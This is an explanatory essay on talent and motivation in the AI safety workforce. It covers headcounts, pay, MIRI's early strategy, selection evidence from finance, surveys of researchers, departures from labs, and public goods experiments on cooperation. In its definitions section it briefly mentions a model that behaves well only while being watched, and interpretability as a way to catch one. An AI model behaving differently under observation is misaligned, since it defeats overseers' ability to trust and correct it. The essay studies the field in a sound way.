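# Talent and motivation in the AI safety workforce

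## The claim and the people it is about

AI safety is the research, engineering and policy work that aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Its workforce is much smaller than the one making AI systems more capable. Some people hope the smaller group can still compete with the larger one. They reason that people work on safety because they care about others, that such people work well together, and that working well together can make up for smaller numbers. They often also hope that if enough people came to see building ever more powerful AI as disreputable, fewer of the best engineers would do it.

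Put like that, it sounds like one idea. It is really five, and most of them could fail without the others' help.

1. *Different people.* Those who choose safety work are more altruistic than those who choose work on making AI more able. Somebody would have to measure both groups in the same way and find a gap, and the gap would have to exist before people took their jobs, which social scientists call selection. If the jobs themselves produce the difference (socialisation), safety organisations are not drawing on a special kind of person at all.
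2. *Better cooperation.* Altruistic people share information and divide work better than others, and fewer of them free ride, that is, take the benefit of a common effort without contributing. The effect would have to show up among colleagues with careers, credit and funding at stake, and it would have to survive disagreement about what the common good *is*.
3. *Better organisations.* An organisation built on a social goal gets more out of its people than one built on profit. The gain would have to exceed whatever a richer competitor can buy by paying more, and it would have to last once the organisation grows and hires people who came for the salary.
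4. *Success against larger rivals.* A small, well-coordinated group can counter a bigger one. The task has to be one where coordination makes up for numbers, such as a discovery that everyone else then copies. The rival also has to be worse coordinated, which is a strange thing to assume of a company. Companies have managers, contracts and a payroll for exactly this purpose.
5. *Social pressure.* Reputation changes who takes jobs in AI. Enough people would have to turn jobs down because of what others think of them, and those people would have to be hard to replace. If the next candidate does the job as well, a refusal costs the company a few weeks of recruiting.

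The first four depend on one another. Without a difference in people, there is no special reason to expect better cooperation, and without better cooperation or better organisations, a small group facing a large one is simply outnumbered. Social pressure doesn't depend on them. It requires only disapproval, so it could work even if safety researchers were no kinder than anyone else, and it could fail even if they were exceptionally kind.

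### What the words mean

Altruism is the willingness to give something up to benefit others. Prosocial motivation is narrower. It is the part of a worker's effort that comes from caring about the good the work does, regardless of pay. A trader who gives half her salary to charity is an altruist, but she may not care about trading. A nurse who would work just as hard for less pay because the patients need it has prosocial motivation. A mission is a social goal that an organisation names as its purpose and uses to recruit. An organisation with a mission is mission-driven whether it is non-profit or for-profit.

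None of these belongs to the safety side by definition. When Elon Musk and Sam Altman co-founded OpenAI in 2015, they promised to build AI that would "benefit humanity", as the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson recalls in *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* (Mint, 2026). An engineer who joins such a company to speed up cures for disease is prosocially motivated, and may be sincere but wrong about the consequences.

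Capability work is research and engineering meant to increase what AI systems can do. It covers pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model), reinforcement learning for performance, and the infrastructure for both. Safety work is research, engineering and policy work meant to reduce the chance that AI systems cause serious harm. Both definitions depend on the purpose of the work, and many jobs serve both purposes.

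Interpretability is the attempt to work out which computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour. Being able to read those computations might help an inspector catch a model that behaves well only while somebody is watching, and might also help a developer find out why a model fails at arithmetic and fix it.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is harder to classify as safety work. People compare pairs of answers from a model. Engineers train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, then adjust the first model until its answers score well with the second. Safety researchers did much of the early work because they wanted a way to teach a machine goals that nobody can write down as a formula. Their aim was largely safety, but the same method turned raw text predictors into chat assistants that people pay for, which helped launch an industry.

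Evaluations test what a model can do, including whether it can break into a computer network or help someone make a weapon. A company can hardly hold back a dangerous model if it can't tell the model is dangerous. But developers also try to score well on difficult public tests, and they can use a high score to sell their models.

Defining the work by its purpose makes it possible to classify a job without first settling how it affects the world. But it also puts the claim about different people at risk of becoming circular. If "safety worker" comes to mean "person who means well", then safety workers are more altruistic by definition, and no survey could show otherwise. The definition therefore has to refer to the purpose of the *work*, whatever the worker's motives. Somebody who tests models for dangerous abilities because the job pays well is doing safety work, and speeding up training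 runs is capability work even when the person does it out of love for humanity.

### How many people, and what they earn

The most detailed public tally of safety organisations dates from September 2025. Its compiler estimated that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents (two people working half time make one), with roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. His estimate for 2022 was 400, with 300 in technical research and 100 in the other areas. He found organisations with the help of an AI search tool, then visited their websites and estimated the staff of each. On his fitted curve, the technical workforce grows by 21 per cent a year and doubles in just over three and a half years.

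The number is less reliable than it looks. People in the field pointed out that it counts staff at organisations known for AI safety, which leaves out many Chinese groups and academics who work on the subject under another name. The tally lists 10 technical staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a researcher there put the figure nearer 18. Other entries are too high. The tally counts 25 people at a Cambridge institute, though a staff member there thought perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the risks of advanced AI. Apart Research appears twice in the technical list, once with 10 staff and once with 40.

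About 220 of the tally's 645 technical jobs are at organisations listed under interpretability or evaluations. A reader who doubts that these two lines of work reduce risk on balance could therefore exclude about a third of the technical field.

Counting safety staff inside the frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models, is harder still because the companies will not disclose the figures. When they declined to give them to Olson in early 2026, she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, for an estimate. The firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people doing safety-related work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It used a broad definition that included temporary fellows and people who hunt for security bugs for a reward. Glass.ai found 373 people out of more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4 per cent.

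OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the figures too low and again declined to supply better ones. Anthropic, which has 119 safety staff by this estimate, told Olson that safety was "not siloed into one function". That answer suits Anthropic, but it is also a fair criticism of the method. If an engineer spends two days a week making a model refuse dangerous requests and three making it faster, a search of job titles will count her either entirely as safety staff or not at all. The 2025 tally, which counts dedicated teams, gives Anthropic 40 technical safety staff. Anthropic was hiring quickly in the months between the two counts, so growth may explain some of the threefold difference, but definitions probably explain much of it.

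The other side of the ratio needs as much care, because the eleven thousand employees are not all capability researchers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the industry, found that sales and related roles made up 31 per cent of Anthropic's open positions and 28 per cent of OpenAI's, up from 17 and 18 per cent a year before. Vacancies show where a company is growing rather than how its current staff are divided, but these figures are still a reason not to count every employee as a researcher. The total also undercounts the industry, since it covers only four companies and leaves out Meta and every Chinese developer.

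If half of those 11,000 people do capability work, the four companies alone employ about five capability workers for every person in the 2025 safety tally. Adding the missing companies would raise the ratio. The estimate is too rough to quote to a decimal place, but no plausible correction would bring the two workforces close to parity.

An alternative to counting safety staff is to count what the companies publish. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* does this for three companies and concludes that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company rests mostly on its output from around 2023. It also acknowledges that its method is flawed because it gives a short blog post the same weight as a year's research. The result is therefore more a reason to distrust reputations than a measure of effort.

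These figures go out of date quickly. The Information once reported that Anthropic had grown from 85 people to 300 within a year and OpenAI from 375 to 770 in less than a year, and both are now much larger. On the safety side, research fellowships expect to turn out between 2,000 and 2,500 people in 2026, about twice the whole workforce in the 2025 tally. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. It is unclear how many fellows will find permanent work in the field, because most arrive young and need supervision from senior researchers, who are scarce. Hiring managers also describe having to choose, especially for senior operations posts, between junior candidates who share the organisation's goals and experienced ones who don't. An organisation that insists on altruism has fewer candidates to choose from and ends up with less experienced staff.

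Frontier laboratories pay researchers more than safety non-profits do, though the size of the gap is less clear. In June 2025, Nolan's *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* described companies scrambling to keep elite researchers with "sky-high pay" and strict noncompete agreements, which stop departing employees from joining a rival for a time. Much of a researcher's pay at a frontier laboratory comes as equity. A non-profit has no shares to give, so its total pay would be lower even if it matched the salary. Within the safety non-profits, technical posts typically pay better than those in recruiting and training newcomers, and people who run organisations often earn little more than researchers.

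The pay gap is between employers, while the claim is about kinds of work, so the gap doesn't establish a single "safety discount". A safety researcher at Anthropic earns a frontier lab's salary, while one at a non-profit may be giving up a lot of money or may never have had an offer from a frontier lab. Economists use the term "compensating wage difference" when a worker accepts less money for a job's attractive features or demands more for its unpleasant ones. Low pay can't be treated as evidence of altruism without knowing what the person turned down.

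### Where the hope came from

The idea of a small dedicated team goes back to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 and which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The founders originally wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, not to make AI safe, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. In an updated preface to *The Plan to Singularity*, his early strategy document, Yudkowsky reduced the technological timeline to three stages of a "seed AI", a program that improves itself, "designed by a private research team". He thought the team could be private and small because he had come to think the engineering might need fewer resources than he had supposed, not because of its members' virtue.

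Around 2003 the institute stopped assuming that a superintelligence would be good by default and began working on how to make it good, under the name Friendly AI. The text that later readers cite most for the institute's strategy is Yudkowsky (2008), a chapter on AI as a positive and negative factor in global risk in the Oxford University Press collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In the draft of that chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) sorts proposals by how many people have to go along with them. A unanimous strategy fails if a single group defects. A majoritarian strategy needs most people in some large body, such as a legislature or a profession, to act a certain way. A local strategy needs only enough talent and money in one place to finish a particular task.

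He thought local strategies were the most plausible in ordinary circumstances, because raising a hundred million dollars is hard but far easier than changing world politics. For AI, his case for a local effort depends on what he calls a first-mover effect. If the first system to cross some threshold, such as the ability to improve itself, settles the outcome for everyone, then somebody has to get Friendly AI right only once, though on the first try and before anyone builds AI to a lower standard. The premise about larger rivals comes from this argument, but people who repeat it tend to leave out the condition that the first move must be decisive. If it isn't, the small team has built only one good system among many.

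The chapter gives much less support to the idea that safety people are fundamentally different from other AI researchers. In describing how a majoritarian strategy could work, Yudkowsky supposes that most AI researchers "will not want to make unFriendly AIs" and will copy a safe method once somebody has found one. In that case, the ordinary researcher has decent enough motives and lacks only the technique. He also gives little reason to hope that moral pressure would reduce the number of capability researchers. He writes that speeding up a desirable technology is a local strategy, while slowing down a dangerous one is a difficult majoritarian strategy and halting one tends to require unanimity, which he regards as impossible.

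*Building toward a Friendly AI team*, part of a series on how to buy reductions in AI risk, describes the institute's plan to attract "and create" people who are "trustworthy, altruistic, hard-working, highly capable" and deeply concerned about the danger. This hiring standard is the closest thing in the early writing to the claim about different people, but it does not show that enough such people exist or that they get along once hired. The piece also does not treat a team at the institute as obviously the right path. *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a strategy series from the same circle, lists a Friendly AI team as one option, alongside others such as raising awareness and confining AI systems.

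Two other documents show what the institute looked for in practice. *Reaching young math/compsci talent* argues for recruiting the young partly because they are "not yet entrenched in careers and status games", which implies that status influences where researchers work and was drawing them elsewhere. Under the *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows*, a commenter encouraging others to apply wrote that strong motivation and interest mattered most, and that applicants did not have to agree with the institute's views. This is a much looser standard of mission match than later accounts of a tightly aligned team suggest.

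At least one critic was arguing against the plan by 2004, and still objects that a small group working fast and in secret has nobody outside to check its reasoning. MIRI eventually moved away from building anything. The 2025 tally lists its technical research as a programme that closed in 2024, and its remaining entry is five people doing advocacy, which is majoritarian work in Yudkowsky's terms.

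## Whether safety work attracts different people

If a hundred safety researchers scored higher than a hundred capability researchers on the same test of generosity, selection could explain the difference. Generous people may have chosen safety work, or safety organisations may have chosen generous applicants. Socialisation could also explain it. Safety researchers might become more generous after several years among colleagues who discuss humanity's future, and capability researchers might become less generous after several years of watching the value of their shares. Attrition could produce the same result if the less committed safety researchers keep leaving for better-paid jobs, because those who stay will look generous even though nobody has changed.

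If generosity comes entirely from selection, a field that keeps doubling its headcount will eventually run out of unusually generous people to hire. If the job itself makes people more generous, an organisation can hire talented engineers who came for the salary and expect their motives to change over time.

A survey of people already in their jobs can't distinguish between these explanations. A study could do so by measuring people before they choose a career and checking several years later which jobs they took, but it would be slow and expensive.

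### Following students into finance

Gill, Heinz and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthiness in the Financial Industry*, did this for banking and insurance. In a 2013 laboratory study, 265 business and economics students at Goethe University Frankfurt rated from one to seven how far they could imagine working in each of fourteen industries. Frankfurt is Germany's financial centre, and roughly 30 per cent of the department's graduates start their careers in finance.

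The students then played a trust game. One player receives 8 euros and can send any whole number of euros to a stranger. The experimenters triple the amount sent, and the stranger decides how much to send back. Someone who cares only about money sends back nothing. Each student played both roles and, as the stranger, committed to how much they would return for each amount they might receive. Gill and colleagues measured trustworthiness by the average share sent back.

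The researchers began tracking the students down again in late 2019. Their final sample was 221 people who had finished their studies and found a permanent job, 75 of them in finance.

| Group | Students | Average share sent back in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Low interest in finance (1 to 4) | 73 | 24.4% |
| Medium interest (5 or 6) | 93 | 21.5% |
| High interest (7) | 99 | 16.6% |
| First job outside finance | 146 | 22.7% |
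| First job in finance | 75 | 14.8% |
| High interest, first job outside finance | 37 | 20.8% |
| High interest, first job in finance | 46 | 11.7% |

Years before they took the job, the people who went into finance had sent back about a third less than everyone else. They were less inclined to repay a stranger's trust, but they don't seem to have been more suspicious of strangers, because the amount they sent as the opening player did not differ significantly from what others sent.

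The 83 students in the bottom two rows had all given finance the top score, and those who ended up working in it were less trustworthy than those who didn't. Employers may have favored a trait that goes along with low trustworthiness, or the more trustworthy students may have changed their minds. The data don't show which, but employers didn't screen out the less trustworthy candidates.

Some of the students had already done internships at banks by 2013, so the banks could have changed them before they were measured. Gill and colleagues checked this by excluding everyone with earlier experience in finance. The gap between future finance workers and the rest grew from about 8 percentage points to about 12. A gap of about 7 points also remained among students in their first three semesters, who all take the same basic courses. This is good evidence for selection, but it doesn't rule out socialisation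 as well. Gill and colleagues cite a well-known experiment in which bankers cheated more after being reminded of their profession. Later attempts to replicate that effect had mixed results.

Students who later went into finance sent back less on average than other students, by about half a standard deviation. That is a large difference between group averages but a poor guide to any one student. Whether a student went into finance accounts for only 5 per cent of the variation in what students sent back, and many future bankers were more trustworthy than many future non-bankers.

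The journal version, *Social Preferences of Young Professionals and the Financial Industry*, adds that students eager to work in finance were also less willing to cooperate. This is closer to the evidence needed to support the hope about AI safety, since it concerns behaviour in a group. According to the working paper, 515 students in Cologne and Düsseldorf were put into groups of three, and each student had 20 tokens to keep or put towards a common good. But the finding about cooperation covers only the careers students wanted, while the one about trustworthiness also covers the jobs they got.

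Gill and colleagues' finding that less trustworthy students tend to go into finance doesn't settle whether the same is true of AI capability work. The pattern didn't extend to every business career, as the study found no significant difference in trustworthiness for people who went into consulting or auditing, the next most common destinations. The direction of selection can also vary by country. The study cites evidence that students in India who cheated in a laboratory task were keener on government jobs, while in Denmark those who cheated less were keener. Whom a job attracts depends on what people think they can do with it, and AI laboratories' recruiting pitches have often combined money, fascinating problems and a chance to save the world.

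### Surveys of safety researchers

The best-known attempt to find out what safety researchers are like is a pair of surveys run in 2024 by AE Studio, a company that also does research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). About 125 alignment researchers answered one survey, and about 250 effective altruists who don't work on alignment answered the other. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, has supplied much of the safety field's staff and funding.

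AE Studio recruited almost everyone by posting on two online forums that these communities read, and promised to donate $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. The survey covered the "Big Five" personality traits: openness to ideas, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood). It also included questions on moral foundations, the considerations people draw on when they judge right and wrong. AE Studio scored these answers for compassion, liberty and traditionalism. Other questions covered risk-taking, self-control and patience about money.

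Alignment researchers and effective altruists both scored higher than the general public on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and neuroticism. Only the effective altruists scored higher on agreeableness, the trait closest to ordinary kindness. The alignment researchers scored slightly below the public average on that trait, but the difference was too small to be meaningful. Both groups scored high on compassion as a moral value, but the effective altruists scored higher, and the alignment researchers put more weight on liberty.

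All of this casts some doubt on the idea that safety researchers are exceptionally kind, but doesn't refute it, because AE Studio had no sample of capability researchers to compare them with.

People who read the results objected to the sample. One respondent said they had heard of the survey through the chat channel of AI Safety Camp, a programme for people starting out in safety research, when the camp's funding was in doubt. They had filled in the form largely to send the camp $40, and weren't sure they counted as an alignment researcher. The camp received 37 of the survey's 93 donations, more than any other organisation. Another reader guessed that the respondents were mostly junior people with spare time.

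AE Studio replied that only 7 of the 124 researchers had named the camp as an organisation they were involved with, about 80 per cent had funding for their work, and about three-quarters had been doing it for over a year. It added that 40 dollars for 15 minutes is a respectable rate.

This answers the complaint about seniority reasonably well, but the complaint about motive less well, because a reward that goes to charity appeals most to people who like giving to charity. If the donation skewed the sample, it was probably towards altruists, which makes the unremarkable score for agreeableness more surprising.

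The 2018 EA Survey, a questionnaire for the whole effective altruism movement, found lower agreeableness, extraversion and neuroticism among effective altruists than AE Studio did. About 1,600 people answered its optional personality questions, and its analysts published the results in 2024, after AE Studio's had appeared. The two sets of results differ most on neuroticism, with AE Studio's effective altruists scoring higher than the public and the men in the EA Survey scoring lower than other men of their age.

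The agreeableness gap probably comes from how the two surveys measured the trait. The EA Survey used only two items per trait. For agreeableness they were "sympathetic, warm" and "critical, quarrelsome", and agreeing with the second lowered the score. AE Studio's questions had no such reversed items. Many effective altruists in the EA Survey described themselves as both fairly warm and quarrelsome, so they look more agreeable on a questionnaire that covers only warmth than on one that covers both.

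The EA Survey also measured empathy. Respondents' self-reported ability to take another person's perspective was similar to that of American undergraduates, but they scored lower on empathic concern, which is feeling for people in trouble. Some of that gap may reflect how many respondents were men. Respondents who reported less perspective-taking were slightly more likely to prioritize long-term causes, which include risks from advanced AI.

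These scales also don't measure whether a person will make sacrifices for others, which is what matters here. People can do that out of duty, or because an argument persuaded them, without feeling much. The EA Survey found only small links between personality and how much people donated, so anyone who infers altruism from a warm personality, or selfishness from a prickly one, will often be wrong. A donation record or a game played with real money would be a better test.

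Both surveys are also old for a field that nearly tripled in size between 2022 and 2025. More recent work tends to cover other topics. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), for example, asks researchers in AI safety and ethics about their fields, their experience and how often they collaborate with other disciplines.

### Different values or different forecasts

Surveys that do include other AI researchers mostly ask what people believe about AI. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked safety researchers, academics and engineers to rate statements from one (strong disagreement) to five (strong agreement). Safety researchers averaged 1.57 on the statement that people overstate the catastrophic risks from AI, while the other two groups averaged 3.27 and 3.57.

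The groups differed less on what researchers ought to do. Asked whether technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, safety researchers averaged 4.71 and the other two groups 3.95 and 3.71, which still indicates clear agreement. The groups barely differed on whether safety work slows progress and wastes time, with safety researchers averaging 2.14 and the others 2.29 and 1.86. Engineers and academics mostly thought the danger was smaller, but they did not seem indifferent to it.

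The safety researchers' averages may come from very few responses. All three match exact sevenths to two decimal places, as one would expect if only seven researchers, or a small multiple of seven, had answered. The difference in beliefs is so large that it would probably still appear in a larger sample, though the exact figures might change.

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues reported a similar result from a larger survey of 524 people who had published at the leading machine-learning conferences. Most respondents did not work on safety, but a strong majority wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

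No known study has compared safety researchers and capability researchers on the same measure of altruism, so the claim that safety work attracts different people has no direct support. It is unknown whether safety researchers are more altruistic than capability researchers, less altruistic, or equally so. Even if a study found a difference among people already in these jobs, it would still be unclear whether selection caused it.

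The missing study, on whether safety work attracts different people or changes them, would not be hard to design. Safety fellowships turn away almost everyone who applies, so they already have lists of people with similar interests, only some of whom will do the fellowship. A fellowship could have all its applicants play a trust game, divide some real money between themselves and a charity, and say what they expect from AI, then follow up with them five years later. Applicants who only just got in and those who only just missed out should be much alike at the start, so if they differ later, the work probably caused the difference.

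Asking about expectations would be essential, because altruism alone doesn't tell a person which job to take. Let M be the extra money and status that a capability job offers, and let *a* be the weight a person gives to the welfare of others. Let C be the good this person expects to do in capability work and S the good they expect to do in safety work. The person takes the capability job if

M + a × (C − S) > 0.

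A perfectly selfish person has *a* = 0 and takes the job that pays more. Someone who thinks safety work does more good has a negative C − S, which outweighs the difference in pay if *a* is large enough. For someone who thinks capability work does more good, a larger *a* makes the capability job more attractive. Altruism strengthens the pull of whichever job a person believes does more good, so a field could have many altruists on both sides, each group convinced that the other is doing harm.

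Some people work on AI capabilities because they hope for cures and cheap energy, and others because they fear what someone else might build. Goedecke, a software engineer who writes about the industry, describes a belief he considers common among AI researchers, that the first true superintelligence would immediately stop everyone else from building another. Anyone who believes this, and thinks they could build a safe one, has a reason to work urgently on capabilities before someone careless succeeds. The Algorithmic Bridge's *the singularity paradox* similarly divides the staff of AI companies into people who build superhuman AI because they fear what happens if they don't and people who would rather build it than do anything else. This division is one commentator's impression, and nobody has counted the two groups. But people in the first group work on capabilities while holding roughly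 the same beliefs about danger that surveys find among safety researchers.

Journalists have found fear of AI among the people building it. Jasmine Sun has spent a long time at AI parties and conferences, interviewing people off the record. According to Qureshi's summary of her findings for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, many researchers expect mass job losses and some think there is a chance that the technology will kill everyone, but they build it anyway. In September 2026, after a resignation at Anthropic, *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*, a New York Times report carried by The Straits Times, described employees at OpenAI, Meta and Google discussing the same fears in private. "It's what we've all been saying," one Anthropic employee wrote in a company chat. The report relies on about a dozen sources, who may well be more worried than their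 colleagues, but it still suggests that fear of AI does not set safety researchers apart from others in the industry.

People also differ in their values. Sun describes one man who thought superintelligent AIs deserved a future more than humans do, though she doesn't believe this view is common in the laboratories. Someone who holds it would still disagree with a person who regards human extinction as the worst possible outcome, even if they agreed on the odds of extinction.

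### People who changed sides

People who have moved between safety work and capability work, or quit altogether, don't look much like misfits in the jobs they left. If the two kinds of work drew on different kinds of people, we would expect them to be misfits, and we would expect few people to move at all.

In October 2026, New York Magazine published interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind in different years. The Chinese commentator 不懂经 (2026) describes the interviews in detail in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* ("Why are top AI researchers starting to desert their own companies?"). These people knew about the risks when they joined, and some joined because of them. They later lost trust in the companies and the people running them.

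Daniel Kokotajlo, who did governance research at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, kept hearing the argument that the company should gather a great deal of power, become a player that others have to take seriously, and then use its power and credibility to do good. He calls this "moral debt", because the company does risky things now and promises to make up for them with good deeds later. Jeff Wu spent six years at OpenAI, where he worked on keeping very capable AI obedient to people's wishes, and then moved to Anthropic. He found that OpenAI stressed the benefits of AI while Anthropic stressed the danger and the irresponsibility of its competitors, though both accounts ended with the company building more powerful models.

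In the formula, C fell for these people, while *a* may not have changed. They had expected to do good from inside and stopped expecting it. This change in belief suggests that a laboratory can recruit altruists for capability work as long as it can persuade them that the work will benefit everyone.

People also tell this story about themselves after leaving, when they may not like to recall having joined for the money. The interviews leave out people who had the same doubts but stayed. The eight did not all fear the same thing. Some objected to military work, while Pamela Mishkin, who led economic research at OpenAI, worried most about what automation would do to people's jobs and wanted the transition to be gentler on them.

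One of the eight, Jacob Coxon, worked on capabilities. He said the job had at first felt much like other mathematical research, with the philosophical questions left to somebody else. He quit Anthropic two months before he would have received his first equity, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). This was a more expensive demonstration of altruism than most safety researchers ever have to make. One person proves nothing about the average researcher, but his case does show why a job title is a poor substitute for measuring altruism.

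Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett went in the other direction. They left Epoch AI in 2025 to found Mechanize, which builds simulated workplaces for training AI agents and aims eventually to automate all work. This looked like desertion to people who had seen Epoch as part of the effort to make AI go well. The founders argue that full automation would make humanity enormously richer, so by their own account they are still trying to do good and disagree only about how. They also stand to become rich themselves, and their public statements can't settle which motive weighs more. It's also debatable whether they changed sides at all, since people on every side of the argument used Epoch's measurements of AI trends. Still, a survey could easily have counted all three in the safety community in 2024 and would count them on the capability side in 2026, though their personalities presumably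 changed little in between.

In 2026 Anthropic moved some of its capability researchers to safety work. This is closer to an experiment, because these people had not chosen a career in safety and no safety organisation had selected them from a pool of applicants. If they came to care more about others in the new job, that would be socialisation. If they were much like their new colleagues from the first day, the two groups had probably never differed, at least within that company. Distinguishing between these explanations would require testing the researchers before the move. The comparison would also be biased if people volunteered to move, and many may have. Coxon described Anthropic staff as willing to switch to duller, less prestigious tasks for the company's mission, and said they called themselves "ants".

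Alex Turner's departure from Google DeepMind comes closest to a disagreement purely about values. Turner worked on alignment there for more than two years. NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* reports that he resigned in July 2026 over Google's contract with the Pentagon, which he thought lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. A colleague could share all his forecasts about superintelligence and still be happy to work for a company that supplies an army. But even this dispute is partly about facts. Google says it still opposes using AI for domestic mass surveillance, or in autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, and Turner replies that nothing binds the company to that position.

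## Whether altruistic people cooperate better

Even if safety researchers are unusually altruistic, that would help them against a larger workforce only if altruistic people also work together better. Economists have studied a simple version of this question for decades, mostly with one laboratory game.

### The public goods game

Four players each hold 20 tokens. Each decides privately how many to keep and how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter then pays every player 0.4 tokens for each token in the pot, no matter who put it there. If a player gives *g* tokens and the four players together give *G*, that player ends up with

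20 − g + 0.4 × G.

If everyone gives everything, the pot holds 80 tokens and each player ends with 32. If nobody gives, each keeps 20. If three players give everything and the fourth gives nothing, the pot holds 60 tokens and each player receives 24. The free rider also keeps the original 20 and ends with 44. Compared with everyone giving everything, the free rider gains 12 tokens and each of the others loses 8.

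A selfish player therefore gives nothing, whatever the others do. Each token given costs 1 and brings back 0.4, a loss of 0.6. But it also pays the three other players 0.4 each, or 1.2 in all. Let *a* be the weight a person gives to the welfare of others, as in the earlier formula for choosing between safety and capability work. Giving makes sense when

1.2 × a > 0.6,

which means when *a* is above one half. A player who cares about strangers slightly more than half as much as about himself gives all 20 tokens, and one who cares slightly less than half as much gives none. Neither takes any notice of the other players' choices, because a token costs the giver 0.6 and benefits the others by 1.2 whether the pot is empty or full.

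How altruistic people must be to contribute depends on the rules of the game. With three players and a return of 0.6 per token, the giver loses 0.4 and the others gain 1.2 in total, so it is enough to value others' gains one third as much as one's own. An employer can likewise get the same help from less altruistic researchers by giving them more credit for helping their colleagues.

### Most people give if others do

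In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) had 44 students in Zurich play the four-player game once. Each student made an ordinary contribution and also filled in a table stating how much they would give if the others gave an average of 0 tokens, 1 token, and so on up to 20. In each group, a die roll decided whose table would count for real money.

An altruist like the one in the arithmetic would write 20 in every box, but none of the students did. Half of them (22) were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. Thirteen were free riders, who wrote 0 in all 21 boxes. Six matched the others up to about 10 tokens, then gave less and less as the others gave more. Of the remaining three, one always gave a single token and two followed no clear pattern.

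The conditional cooperators also tended to contribute slightly less than the others did. Only four matched the others exactly, and about 12 per cent of the group's entries were higher than the others' contributions.

The pattern seen in the small sample of 44 students has held up. *Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations. Conditional cooperation was again the most common pattern, free riding was frequent, and very few people gave a substantial amount regardless of what others did.

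This is hard to reconcile with the idea that altruism alone produces cooperation. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* notes that standard theories of altruism, and of "warm glow" (the pleasure of giving), imply that a person gives the same amount regardless of how much others give. *Conditional Cooperation* (Gächter, 2007) describes an experiment by Palfrey and Prisbrey that tried to separate these motives. Altruism did not explain what people contributed, though some people enjoyed giving and others made mistakes.

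Conditional cooperators can still count as altruists. The Zurich students played once, anonymously, so they could not earn a reputation or expect a favour in return. But their willingness to give depended on how much they expected others to give, so it can easily break down when people play repeatedly.

Suppose three players in a group of four each give the average of what the other members gave in the previous round, and the fourth always gives nothing. If the three start at 12 tokens, they give 8 in the second round, about 5 in the third and fewer than 4 in the fourth. Without the free rider, they would have stayed at 12. If they each gave a tenth less than the average, contributions would fall even without a free rider, but more slowly. Fischbacher and colleagues suggest that this is why contributions decline in almost every repeated version of the game.

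Matching can also raise contributions. If the fourth player always gives 20, the three matchers go from giving 12 to nearly 15 and then to more than 16. Across four studies, Weber and Murnighan (2008), in *Suckers or Saviors?*, found that a person who contributed consistently led others in the group to contribute more. The consistent contributors did not appear to lose by this and often gained. A few dependable people may therefore help a team more than a modest rise in everyone's generosity.

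Some researchers doubt that disappointment explains the decline. In most of these experiments, players see both what the others gave and how much they themselves earned, so they might be learning that giving loses money. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) separated the two kinds of information in a public-goods game with 616 Swiss participants and concluded that self-interested learning matters more than fair-minded conditional cooperation. If they are right, some people give early on because they misunderstand the rules, so early giving is partly a measure of confusion rather than altruism.

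This objection has some force, but it can't explain all the results. The Zurich students all answered ten test questions about the rules correctly before they played, and they filled in their tables without seeing any results they could learn from. Experimenters who put generous people together also find that the decline depends on who else is in the group, which learning about the payoffs wouldn't explain.

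### Putting generous people together

Gächter and Thöni (2005), in *Social Learning and Voluntary Cooperation Among Like-Minded People*, ran the most direct test. They had 231 first-semester students at the University of St. Gallen play in groups of three, with 20 tokens each and a return of 0.6. In the sessions with sorting, 126 of the students began with a single round of the game. The experimenters then ranked everyone in a session by how much they had given and put them into new groups of three in that order, from the most generous to the least. They told the students how they had formed the groups and what each new groupmate had given, and each group then played ten more rounds.

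For comparison, the other 105 students played their ten rounds in random groups. The experimenters afterwards divided these into thirds by how much they had contributed. The table covers only the sessions in which players could not punish one another.

| Class of group | Given in the single first round | Ten-round average, sorted groups | Ten-round average, matching third of random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
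| Most generous | 18.1 | 18.4 | 14.1 |
| Middle | 10.1 | 15.0 | 9.7 |
| Least generous | 0.8 | about 8 | about 5 |
| All | 9.7 | 13.9 | 9.5 |

(The two rounded figures for the least generous groups follow from the other averages.)

The top groups gave nearly all their tokens, and most of their members still gave all 20 in the last round, when nobody had anything more to gain from keeping the others happy. The top groups also outperformed the best third of the random groups, a demanding comparison because the experimenters had picked those groups for their good results. But there were only six top groups, with 18 people in total.

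The middle groups are perhaps more relevant to an ordinary workplace. Their members gave only half their tokens at first, but 15 once they were playing with people like themselves. Gächter and Thöni speculate that many people are willing to cooperate but hold back until they know there is no serious free rider in their group. If so, a team can cooperate well without unusually altruistic members, as long as it keeps out the few people who would exploit everyone else.

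The least generous students had given almost nothing in the single round, but to the experimenters' surprise, they gave about 8 tokens on average once they were in a group together, and stopped only at the end. They may have realised that there was nobody generous left to exploit, so they could only make money by cooperating with each other. Selfish people can evidently cooperate for a while when they profit from it, and a company can keep rewarding cooperation for as long as it likes.

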